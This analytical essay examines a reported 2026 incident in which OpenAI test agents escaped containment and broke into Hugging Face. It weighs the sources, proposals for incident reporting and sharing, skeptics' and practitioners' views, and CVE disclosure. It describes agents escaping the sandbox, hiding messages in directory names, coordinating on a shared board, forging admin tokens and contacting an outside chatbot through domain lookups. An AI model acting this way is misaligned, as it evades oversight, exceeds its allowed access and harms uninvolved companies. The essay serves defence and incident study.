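Four accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR with Redwood Research, and JFrog, partly corroborate one another. Records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face support the date of the first command on a Hugging Face server, but the finding that about 700 agents took part rests only on OpenAI's data, which METR examined. The accounts are also not fully independent, as breached.company describes them, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline and METR relied on both companies for some technical details.

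Corrections can change what a defender should do. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* tracks Hugging Face's edits to its timeline. On 30 July, Hugging Face clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test. It added that an unknown third party had set up the exposed application on Modal and labelled it CyberGym, and that the application had an entry point the official CyberGym software lacks. Someone who had read only the 27 July version might have warned every CyberGym user about a vulnerability their copy did not have. Hugging Face also softened its description of the stolen datasets, from benchmark answers to files apparently connected to the benchmarks.

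Dubach sorts claims into confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected, labels a team could also use in its own notes. "Assessed" is especially useful for attribution because it shows that a named source made a judgement, so readers don't mistake it for an observation.

Checking the original source doesn't always catch a mistake, because the original can be wrong too. Hugging Face's first notice misdescribed one of the flaws, and anyone relying on it would have copied the error. Only the later timeline, or a second party with its own logs, could have exposed it.

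### Forms made for agents

Better records would prevent some of these problems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose what a report on an AI agent security incident should contain. It found no existing standard for such reports. Several of the proposed fields come in pairs, one for what the designers intended and one for what happened, and the July incidents show why that would help.

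| Proposed field | What it would have recorded |
|---|---|
| Possible and actual autonomy | Which steps GTG-1002's operators could approve, and which they did approve |
| Planned and actual arrangement of agents | OpenAI's agents were meant to work alone, but about 1,200 used a shared message board |
| Available and actual use of tools | The package server was there to install software, and agents used it to reach the internet |
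| Everything the agent read and wrote | The directory names in which OpenAI's agents hid their messages |

The information in the first row would have been the most useful for the argument over Anthropic's "80–90%" figure. C0062 has no place for it because ATT&CK describes what attackers do, not who or what decided to do it.

Pustozerova and colleagues wrote mainly about attacks on the agent, such as slipping it malicious instructions. They suggest the same description could also cover incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. So far, the description's fields are a preliminary list in a research paper, and there is no agreement on which should be compulsory.

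Their answer to the privacy problem would remove useful detail from public reports. They sensibly recommend that companies keep much more in their logs than they publish, since full transcripts contain passwords and personal data. But they also want standard reports to avoid narrative and use broad categories so that readers can't identify the victim, which would make a public report rather like an OECD entry. Hugging Face's timeline was useful because it gave the order of events and the individual requests, and a form made up only of categories would have left out both.

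What investigators can find also depends on how long companies keep their logs. According to the paper, the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, so a company that kept logs for only six months might have had no record left to find.

### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues address a different failure, in which someone finds a flaw in an AI system and either doesn't know whom to tell or tells only one company. Of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, eight pass information on to other organisations and three accept anonymous reports. Their own system, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. Reporters state early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, then see only the questions that apply. FLARE-AI then produces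 a machine-readable file that the reporter can keep or send to several developers, databases and government agencies at once.

A demonstration version of FLARE-AI is online, and some recipients have committed to accept its reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE, Hugging Face and the OECD helped design it. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

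FLARE-AI might have helped Hugging Face only a little in July. It chooses recipients automatically when the reporter names the model involved, and Hugging Face didn't know which model was attacking. Hugging Face could have sent the report to every large developer by hand, but OpenAI had read the public disclosure and still failed to recognise its own agents until the two companies compared specific evidence, such as stolen credentials. A shared form helps a developer recognise its agents only if the victim includes such details and the developer searches its records for them.

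### A sharing centre for AI

Many industries exchange this kind of detail privately through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, whose members warn one another about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for one devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a single sector, and that it would spread information about threats to AI systems across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security and two other bodies.

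Progress on a US AI information-sharing centre has been slow. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described the centre in February as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could give no completion date. Companies can already share information voluntarily under a January 2025 playbook, which explains how partners can send CISA AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities and what the agency does with them (CISA, 2025).

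The US government started a narrower scheme sooner. On 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) carried Reuters' report that the government had set up a group of AI developers and providers of essential services. Its members are to avoid duplicating work and to share software vulnerabilities that AI systems find. This sharing would cover flaws like those in Artifactory, but not necessarily an account of agents using them to break into another company. The White House did not name the developers taking part.

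In October President Trump announced another task force to coordinate with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that it left out CISA, the agency with the existing playbook. The task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), members met on 12 November and discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but they adopted no rule.

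For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance. Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, the company whose faulty test environments led to all four of Anthropic's intrusions. They disclose that several recommendations could bring Irregular business, but those recommendations concern testing, auditing and standards more than sharing.

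A working AI centre would bring private indicators to more companies than Anthropic's agreements do, perhaps including the hospitals and manufacturers that received none in 2025. It would do less for the public record, because outside researchers still couldn't check what members exchange, and a list like ProArch's could keep circulating if nobody with the real indicators was free to contradict it. The centre could reduce that problem by publishing short notices on which public indicators its members had confirmed or ruled out, without releasing new ones.

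The legal basis for all such sharing was uncertain in November. A 2015 law protects US companies from liability when they exchange threat indicators with one another or the government, and EconoTimes reported that it was due to expire on 11 December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, company lawyers will have a new reason to advise against sharing while the government is trying to encourage more of it.

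## Why do skeptics and practitioners use the same report differently?

In July 2026 Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which sells security training, joined the institute's panel on the Hugging Face intrusion. In October he told the trade publication CSO Online that labs had no excuse for being surprised each time an agent got out. Lee is skeptical of the labs' explanations, and he is also a practitioner, meaning someone who defends systems or advises the people who do. He can be both because a skeptic judges whether a claim is established, while a practitioner has to decide whether an action is worth taking even if the claim is uncertain, often before the evidence is available.

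The skeptics also disagree with one another. Some suspect the labs of seeking publicity, some accept the facts but see ordinary security failures, and others think OpenAI is understating a problem with its models' behaviour.

### Was it publicity?

When a lab announces that its model broke out of a test, it also tells customers how capable the model is. OpenAI's first statement mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and in August the company called the incident a "warning shot". TechFinitive's *Hugging Face attack isn’t an AI wake-up call* suggested that OpenAI hoped companies would conclude they needed AI to protect them from AI. *AI Experts Say That the ‘Rogue AI’ Scare Was Overblown* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, added a political motive by saying that large AI companies stand to gain from regulation. Yann LeCun had made a similar charge in the 2025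 dispute over Anthropic's espionage report.

The evidence is much better than it was in 2025, though, because Hugging Face, the victim, had its own logs and published five days before OpenAI came forward. A staged incident would have needed Hugging Face's help. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent" and found it "quite mind-blowing" that the attack was autonomous.

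Evidence also comes from people who don't sell AI models. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports on unauthorised actions that the UK's AISI found in its own tests, and mentions the suspicion of a stunt. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green links to work by SentinelOne, Transluce and other outside researchers, who keep finding traces of agents' activity on public websites.

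The milder charge that OpenAI described a real event in flattering terms seems fair for July, but not for the August report, in which OpenAI admitted that its responders had traced an alert to the agents and let the test continue. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a passage that describes the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Many of these episodes may be minor, but labs that wanted attention would have little reason to keep so many of them private.

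### Was it just bad security?

Marius Horatau, a security engineer who writes for the learning platform Uphack, accepts OpenAI's facts but rejects its interpretation. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) compares OpenAI's sandbox with a web browser's. Browser makers assume that someone will eventually break out, so they add more barriers and monitoring. OpenAI did not assume this, although it was testing a model trained to find software flaws. Many agents logged in to the package server with the same credential, so the server could not distinguish between them. Horatau concludes that almost everything OpenAI presents as the model's capability is "a joint property of the model and an environment it ran in".

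His best example is from 19 July, after the Hugging Face attack. Another OpenAI model found a signing key and code for forging login tokens, which earlier agents had left in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read. The model used them to make itself an administrator, gained full control of a research cluster, and created public entry points that may have exposed internal systems to the internet. OpenAI had missed the key and code when it cleaned up after an earlier break-in, and a human intruder could have used them too.

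Lee and the other professionals interviewed by CSO Online largely agree with Horatau. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written summary of the 13 October article, includes their comments. Lee said that "there literally was a hole" in the containment and that the agents did not need to be very clever. Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND said the break-in "went on for days, and nobody noticed". Wallach's criticism is fair to OpenAI but a little hard on Hugging Face, which locked the agents out on 13 July. He gives a better example in Mistral, a French AI company that caught its own model trying to leave a test and cut it off. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CSO Online's requests for comment.

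Some of these critics have something to sell too. *'Really embarrassing': SA expert on OpenAI's agent escape* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports Dominic White's view that the agents succeeded through embarrassingly basic flaws. White works for Orange Cyberdefense, which sells security services. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), security executives whose companies build AI agents for defenders said such breakouts were nothing new. One was Snehal Antani, chief executive of Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration testing. Their experience is relevant, but saying they have handled this for years can also help their companies win customers.

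Hermes goes too far in concluding from the interviews that containment is a solved problem. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes an experimenter who found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine could not contain a model skilled at hacking. On the day the CSO Online article appeared, Sabin (2026) reported in *Forget the sandbox* that the security industry was looking beyond traditional sandboxes because agents were getting better at evading restrictions.

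Some agents did not have to escape. AISI had given its agents internet access, and they used it for things AISI had not authorised, as Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*. AISI's results are also the best evidence that the model matters as well as the environment. In the same test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a much larger share of its runs than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models took none. The numbers are small, but poor security alone would not explain such a difference, whereas Horatau's "joint property" allows for it.

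Luke Potter of CovertSwarm, a company that attacks its clients' systems to test them, adjusted his view as more evidence came out. He headlined his 31 July analysis "The containment failed." After OpenAI and Hugging Face published more detail, he wrote *The OpenAI agents didn't go rogue. They went out of scope, together* (Potter). He still rejects the word "rogue", but his new title adds that the agents cooperated, which nobody outside OpenAI could have known in July.

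### Does OpenAI understate an alignment problem?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, has almost the opposite complaint to Horatau's. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's staff know they have a problem but "think the problem is mostly prosaic. It’s not." He stresses that an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board more than once and decided not to stop them. He also notes that at least one model in the 19 July attack on OpenAI belonged to the newer Astra class, so the misconduct was not confined to the model that led the Hugging Face attack.

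The argument is strongest on why the agents attacked, which security engineers tend to pass over. A badly designed package server explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why hundreds of them then chose to break into another company. METR found that agents often knew the attack was outside their task, and OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in training that had nothing to do with hacking.

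David Sancho of TrendAI, which sells security software, writes in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (Sancho, 2026) that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models developed malicious intent, and that both "pursued the objectives they had been given". This reassuring interpretation is a weak answer to Mowshowitz because an alignment failure doesn't require malice. A standard example is an agent that commits a burglary to complete its assignment.

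A better answer is that the incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had turned down the models' safeguards, set them a hacking test and, as Horatau notes, told them to be persistent. OpenAI also addressed alignment in its report. Mowshowitz's own outline of the report lists sections on models that cheat to earn rewards, persistence, and plans to monitor agents' reasoning. The July attack does look like an alignment failure, and "mostly prosaic" understates it. It is much less clear how often similar models would do such things in ordinary office work, and a fuller OpenAI report with more of the agents' reasoning would help answer that only a little.

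The diagnosis of an incident determines which fixes a lab should make. Ken Huang, who runs the AI company DistributedApps.ai, classed one of the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as a failure of operations and the other as a failure of alignment. He wrote in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (Huang, 2026) that "the fix lists barely overlap", so a lab has to choose between them or pay for both. Most other companies cannot retrain a frontier model, so they can work only on access, monitoring and response, whichever skeptic is right.

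### What practitioners say they do

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that also sells training, published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) on 27 July, a month before OpenAI's full report. Hundreds of chief information security officers reviewed the post-mortem, and they evidently did not need to know the agents' motives to start working out what to change.

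The six practitioners below have described what they tell companies to do. Four spoke to CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers, for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026). The others are Sancho and Barracuda's security chief, Arve Kjoelen (2026).

| Practitioner | What the employer sells | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Victor Wieczorek, GuidePoint Security | Security products and consulting | Don't expect AI providers to police their agents the way you would |
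| Kristin Lowery, Optiv | Security products and consulting | List where agents run, which identities they use and what data they can reach |
| Rocky Giglio, Cloud Security Pros | A service that finds customers' agents and collects their logs | Find out which agents are running, what permissions they have and whether anyone keeps their logs |
| Pez Nikpour, Slalom | Consulting | Make someone accountable for each agent |
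| David Sancho, TrendAI | Security software | Limit what agents can reach, and know how quickly you can interrupt them |
| Arve Kjoelen, Barracuda | Security products | Get the fundamentals right, because attackers now exploit familiar weaknesses faster |

Giglio's advice closely matches what his product does, and no one in the table recommends doing nothing. The advice is still mostly sound, and much of it requires more staff time than spending. CRN's experts also admitted that the test conditions differed greatly from those in most businesses.

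Ryan McCurdy, quoted by the software security vendor ReversingLabs, recommends making network and credential access "explicit, temporary, least privileged" and enforcing it separately at each boundary an agent could cross. OpenAI's package server, which had a shared login, did not meet this standard.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who was also on the SANS panel in July, told Scientific American that people had lumped together quite different failures in the 2026 incidents, but that in all of them the agents "weren’t being monitored". Green writes that OpenAI paused some training in September after an agent used domain lookups to contact an outside chatbot, which is a good reason to check unusual routes as well as web traffic. Readers of the SANS diary already had a reason to test their own sandboxes for this.

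In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reduces the response to two questions: whether a company would notice an AI at work in its systems, and whether it could stop the AI quickly. A company can only find out by rehearsing, for example, by running a harmless agent with test credentials over a weekend and timing how long staff take to notice it and cancel all its credentials. Such an exercise might have exposed the alert setting that delayed Hugging Face's response.

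Wieczorek's point about providers implies that customers should ask AI suppliers what their agents can reach and how a customer can stop them. Asking would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's tests. A commentary published by the Cloud Security Alliance notes that the victims had no contract with the lab and were "simply downwind". It adds that any company whose agents hold credentials could harm its own suppliers and partners in the same way.

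Some practitioners use the reports mainly to decide what to ignore. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted four such stories for school technology offices. In three, the weak point was in infrastructure those offices already manage, and the fourth was a controlled study.

### Acting on a doubtful claim

A simple calculation shows how people who disagree about a report can still agree on what to do. Let *p* be the chance that a company suffers a certain kind of attack over the next year, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and *c* the measure's cost for the year. The measure pays for itself, on average, when

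*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives the lowest probability at which it is worth buying, *c* / (*L* × *r*).

A hypothetical company would lose $2 million if an AI agent stole its credentials and moved through its network. It is considering a new detection rule and a rebuild that would separate its systems.

| | Detection rule | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loss prevented (*r*) | 10% | 50% |
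| Cost (*c*) | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Pays above a probability of | 2.5% | 15% |
| Average saving if *p* is 5% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Average saving if *p* is 30% | $60,000 | $300,000 |

A manager who thinks the labs are exaggerating might put the chance at 5% and adopt only the rule. A colleague who takes the reports at face value might put it at 30% and adopt both measures. They would both switch on the rule today despite their different estimates.

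The calculation also shows when further investigation is worthwhile. An investigation that raised the first manager's estimate from 5% to 12% would change nothing, because the rebuild would still cost more than it saved. One that raised someone's estimate from 12% to 18% would justify a $150,000 purchase. Courts and regulators can't assign blame this way and need the skeptic's standard of proof, because a 30% chance that OpenAI was negligent does not justify 30% of a penalty.

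### Where the calculation fails

Nobody knows *p*, because a few published incidents aren't enough to estimate a rate, and *p* depends heavily on what counts as the same kind of attack. Escaped test agents will rarely attack any particular company, but criminals steal credentials all the time. If a detection rule catches both, its owner should count both when estimating *p*, so Kjoelen's view that the attack paths are familiar is a good argument for acting on the reports.

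The value of *r* is nearly as uncertain. Elastic's rule for new service-account tokens ignores requests from a cluster's own servers, so it would probably have prevented nothing against the Hugging Face intruder. Measures also overlap. If the rebuild halves the loss, the rule can reduce only the half that remains. A 30% reduction in that half would save about $30,000, still well above the rule's cost. But the rule adds nothing if it catches only attacks that the rebuild would stop anyway.

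The cost of a security measure is easy to underestimate because false alarms take up staff time. Two a day, at ten minutes each and $60 an hour, would add $7,300 a year to the $5,000 rule. The rule would then be worth its cost only if the probability were above about 6%, so the manager who estimates 5% should leave it off. Acting on a false claim can also do other harm, as when a company blocks an innocent customer's address because it appeared on an unsourced list.

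An average also leaves out whether a company could absorb a $2 million loss or would close. A company that would close should pay more for protection than the formula implies, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

The most serious problem is that *L* covers only the losses of whoever does the calculation. OpenAI decided how well to isolate its agents, but Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers and replace its credentials. A lab that counted only its own losses could follow the formula correctly and still spend far too little on containment.

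## Is there evidence that these writeups improve defence?

The harm an incident report prevents is as hard to measure as the value of a detection rule. The 2026 writeups almost certainly led the US government to set deadlines for fixing two flaws. There are no public figures on how many companies installed JFrog's fixes, and no public case of a defender catching an attack with a rule taken from the reports.

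### From publication to a caught attack

Publication is the weakest evidence that a writeup helped, because it shows only that the information is available. A citation shows that someone noticed the writeup, and a changed rule or setting shows that someone acted on it. An installed patch is stronger evidence, because it removes a known flaw from a particular machine. The strongest evidence is a caught attack, because only that shows that the information helped against a real intruder. However, defenders might have changed the rule or setting, installed the patch or caught the attack without the writeup.

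| Evidence | Best example from 2026 | Did a public writeup cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | OpenAI's 37-page report and METR's 91-page report | Not applicable |
| Citation | A Dutch government advisory links to OpenAI's first statement | Yes, though the advisory would probably have appeared anyway |
| Changed rule or setting | CISA set deadlines for two flaws the day after OpenAI's report | Almost certainly |
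| Patch installed | JFrog updated its cloud customers | No, OpenAI had reported the flaws privately |
| Attack caught | Anthropic found three past intrusions after OpenAI's announcement | Probably, but the announcement contained little technical detail |

Citations of these writeups are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of better defence. NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), the Dutch advisory, came out on 31 July, four days after JFrog published 13 flaws, and JFrog's disclosure was itself reason enough to issue an advisory. The OECD entry on the flaws states that no actual harm had occurred yet, although Hugging Face had disclosed its break-in before JFrog published anything.

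### The day after OpenAI's report

CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, flaws that someone has already used in an attack, and gives US federal agencies deadlines for fixing them. On 27 August it added two flaws that OpenAI had named the day before, CVE-2026-66384 in Artifactory and CVE-2026-53362 in Linux. Agents had used the Linux flaw to take over one of OpenAI's machines on 19 July. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*, the deadlines were 10 September for Artifactory and 30 August for Linux. SecurityWeek found no other reports of anyone exploiting the Linux flaw, so OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted CISA to list it.

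The listing gave administrators information they could not get from JFrog. JFrog had published CVE-2026-66384 on 12 August and rated it medium. stack.watch's *Artifactory JFrog Artifactory*, a page that tracks the product's flaws, scores it 5.3 out of 10, below the average of 6.5 for this year's Artifactory flaws. A team that fixed the most severe flaws first would have reached it late. JFrog's summary table has no column for whether anyone has exploited a flaw, and OpenAI's report supplied that information.

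OpenAI's report had less effect where it left out the CVE. Two other weaknesses it described, without CVEs, closely match flaws that JFrog published in July. But on 3 September, stack.watch showed only two Artifactory flaws in CISA's catalogue, neither from July. This is most likely because CISA lists flaws by CVE and OpenAI had given only one for Artifactory. Attackers would have learned little from the other CVEs, since the fixes were already public.

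Naming a single CVE also misled readers. The Stack wrote that OpenAI's agents had used CVE-2026-66384 to escape their sandbox, but OpenAI links that CVE only to the separate attack on its own systems.

### Who installed the fixes?

JFrog updated its cloud service itself and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. A public writeup could have persuaded those customers to act sooner, but JFrog has not said how many did. The Stack also could not establish how many organisations had left their copies open to the internet.

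JFrog published more flaws on 12, 25 and 28 August, and an administrator on the newest branch had to upgrade again each time to stay protected. The July release still contained CVE-2026-66384, so when JFrog called OpenAI's system "fully patched", it may have meant that the system had private fixes, or only that it was patched against the flaws JFrog knew about at the time.

It is also unclear whether anyone else exploited the July flaws. CISA's catalogue doesn't list them, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, because the catalogue also omits the two that OpenAI's agents apparently used.

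There is much better evidence about CVE-2026-82329, the flaw JFrog disclosed on 28 August. It lets anyone who can reach an unpatched copy with default settings become an administrator. The security firm watchTowr told The Stack that attackers had been doing this to its decoy servers since 1 September. CISA listed the flaw the next day. Fastly, which sells protection for websites, warns that the patch does not cancel administrator tokens an attacker has already created, and some of these never expire. Even good upgrade figures would therefore overstate how many companies were safe.

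Neither JFrog nor OpenAI has said who found this flaw, so nobody can show that the July publicity led to its discovery. But the publicity may well have drawn attention to the product. By early September, stack.watch had counted 44 Artifactory flaws published in 2026 and none in 2025. All but one of the 44 came out after Hugging Face's disclosure. Customers are safer once they install the fixes, but until then attackers have more known flaws to try.

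### Has a rule caught an attack?

Elastic and other firms recommended detection rules within days of Hugging Face publishing its timeline, but no organisation seems to have reported catching an attack with one. Sysdig came close when it recognised JADEPUFFER's return, partly by an email address that Sysdig itself had published. However, it was watching the same machine as before and already had the address, so it didn't need the publication.

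Anthropic's search, which it began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, is the best example of a public account leading someone to discover real intrusions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also reported in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Meta's report. OpenAI had published only a short statement when Anthropic started looking, so Anthropic's search is a good argument for announcing incidents quickly but provides little evidence about the value of a long technical report.

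OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI judged this after it knew what to look for. Most defenders couldn't copy the system because they can't read an intruder's reasoning.

The rules may have worked despite the lack of published successes. Companies have little reason to announce an attack that they stopped in its first minute, and AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Stopped attacks would be the best evidence that these writeups improve defence, but they are what companies are least likely to record.

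### Access for incident responders

Hugging Face said it was passing its complaint about blocked requests on to the providers, but it never named them, so outsiders can't check whether they changed their filters. The only documented changes came from OpenAI, which admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, it-daily reported. OpenAI also gave METR's investigators an unfiltered model.

Both arrangements were for people already dealing with OpenAI about this incident, so they aren't evidence that a hospital could get the same access during a break-in. To find out whether access has improved more widely, someone would have to compare how often commercial models refuse to analyse real incident logs now with how often they refused in July. There are no public figures for either date.

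Companies can follow Hugging Face's advice to keep a model ready on their own hardware without a provider's permission, but doing so costs money. One reader asked under the post whether a company without expensive servers could do this kind of analysis. Another replied that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, were enough to run GLM-5.2. Nobody has counted how many companies followed the advice.

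### What studies of threat intelligence found

Threat intelligence is information about attackers that defenders buy or share. Researchers have studied its quality for years, but they have mostly looked at human attackers and lists of indicators.

*Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2019 USENIX Security paper by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of suspicious IP addresses and eight feeds of malware hashes. It measured how much each feed listed, how much it shared with the others, how quickly it reported threats and how accurate it was. It found serious limits in coverage and accuracy. Most feeds also overlapped little, so a defender who subscribes to one will miss most of what the others list.

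Paying for threat intelligence does not solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2020) compared two leading commercial services with each other and with four large free feeds. Even for 22 groups that both vendors tracked, the vendors' indicators overlapped by only 2.5 to 4.0% on average. When both services listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average.

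This is an argument for publishing more, because a new writeup will probably contain evidence that a reader's existing services lack. A later study, *Helping Hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2022), supports this. It followed a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members who shared threat information during the pandemic. The group's free blocklist mostly repeated what industry sources already had, but existing systems recognised only about a quarter of its COVID-19-related domains, compared with 58% of the whole list. Sharing added most where the group concentrated on a new threat, and Hugging Face's logs of an AI intruder are a similar case.

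The 2020 study also included interviews with 14 professionals who used paid intelligence. They worried less about gaps in coverage than the researchers had expected, and seemed to care more about saving analysts' time than about detecting as many threats as possible. The reports from OpenAI and METR total 128 pages, so an analyst who spends two minutes on each page needs more than four hours to read them before writing any rules. A short summary of which logs to search would probably help more companies than another long narrative.

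None of these studies measured whether readers suffered fewer break-ins, and none involved AI agents. Their results on indicators probably overstate how useful a list of indicators would be against an intruder like the one at Hugging Face, which kept changing its addresses. The interview findings apply better, because the people reading the reports are still just as short of time.

Newer work on AI doesn't fill the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing research and databases but does not study analysts at work. It reports that AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, showed just 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. It mainly covers attacks on AI systems, so it says little about defending an ordinary network from an AI attacker.

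### What detail gives attackers

Fastly's counts of attempts to exploit CVE-2026-82329 show what can happen when working attack code becomes public.

| Date | Attempts Fastly saw | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | None | JFrog disclosed the flaw and released a fix |
| 29–30 August | Fewer than ten a day | Nothing that Fastly mentions |
| 31 August | About 75,000 | Security companies began testing, and sent about 73,000 of these |
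| 1 September | About 171,000 | Someone published a working exploit |
| 2 September | About 406,000 | Mass scanning spread |

Excluding the security companies' tests, attempts rose from roughly 2,000 on 31 August to about 171,000 the next day. Most of this was indiscriminate scanning of sites that may not have run Artifactory, so the number of victims didn't grow as fast. Some of the increase would probably have happened even if the exploit hadn't been made public, because the security companies had evidently worked out the attack before then.

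The same details gave defenders an unusually good indicator. The flaw makes Artifactory trust an empty key, so an attacker's request has to carry that key's fingerprint, which never changes. Fastly published the fingerprint. In its summary, Fastly also advises readers to treat any success reply from the relevant address as proof of a break-in, but it explains elsewhere that legitimate servers get the same reply. Searching for the reply and the fingerprint together would keep a team from investigating its own legitimate machines.

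Hugging Face, OpenAI and JFrog each drew the line in a different place.

| Company | What it published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Lines of attack code and evidence from its own systems | The hidden payload and some addresses |
| OpenAI | A timeline to the minute and the names of the vulnerable components | All code, the agents' instructions and most of the Artifactory CVEs |
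| JFrog | CVEs, affected versions and short descriptions | Which flaws OpenAI's agents had used |

Hugging Face took only a small risk by publishing its code because it had already fixed the vulnerabilities. The passages Willison quotes use placeholders for the payload and an IP address but still show defenders how the attack worked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report contains no code and omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. The prompt would mainly interest other labs, but the report also lacks CVEs, which matter to anyone who runs Artifactory.

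JFrog's omission is the hardest to defend because administrators needed to know which flaws an intruder had already used, and JFrog could have told them without explaining how to repeat the attack. CISA's quick response to OpenAI's report suggests that this information can be more useful to defenders than a long description.

Delaying publication is most useful before a patch exists, when attackers could use the details immediately and most defenders could only switch something off. After a patch is out, the details still help attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it, but they also help defenders decide what to fix first and search their old logs. OpenAI's report described CVE-2026-66384 two weeks after JFrog had published the fix. With CVE-2026-82329, customers had only four days before someone released an exploit.

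A vendor can't keep a flaw secret for long after releasing the patch, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. JFrog also had to tell customers who couldn't upgrade quickly to add their own random key, which gave attackers a strong hint about where to look. Withholding exploit code for a few weeks after that still slows down less skilled attackers. But if someone has already exploited the flaw, the vendor should say so when it releases the patch, because withholding that fact mostly slows down defenders.
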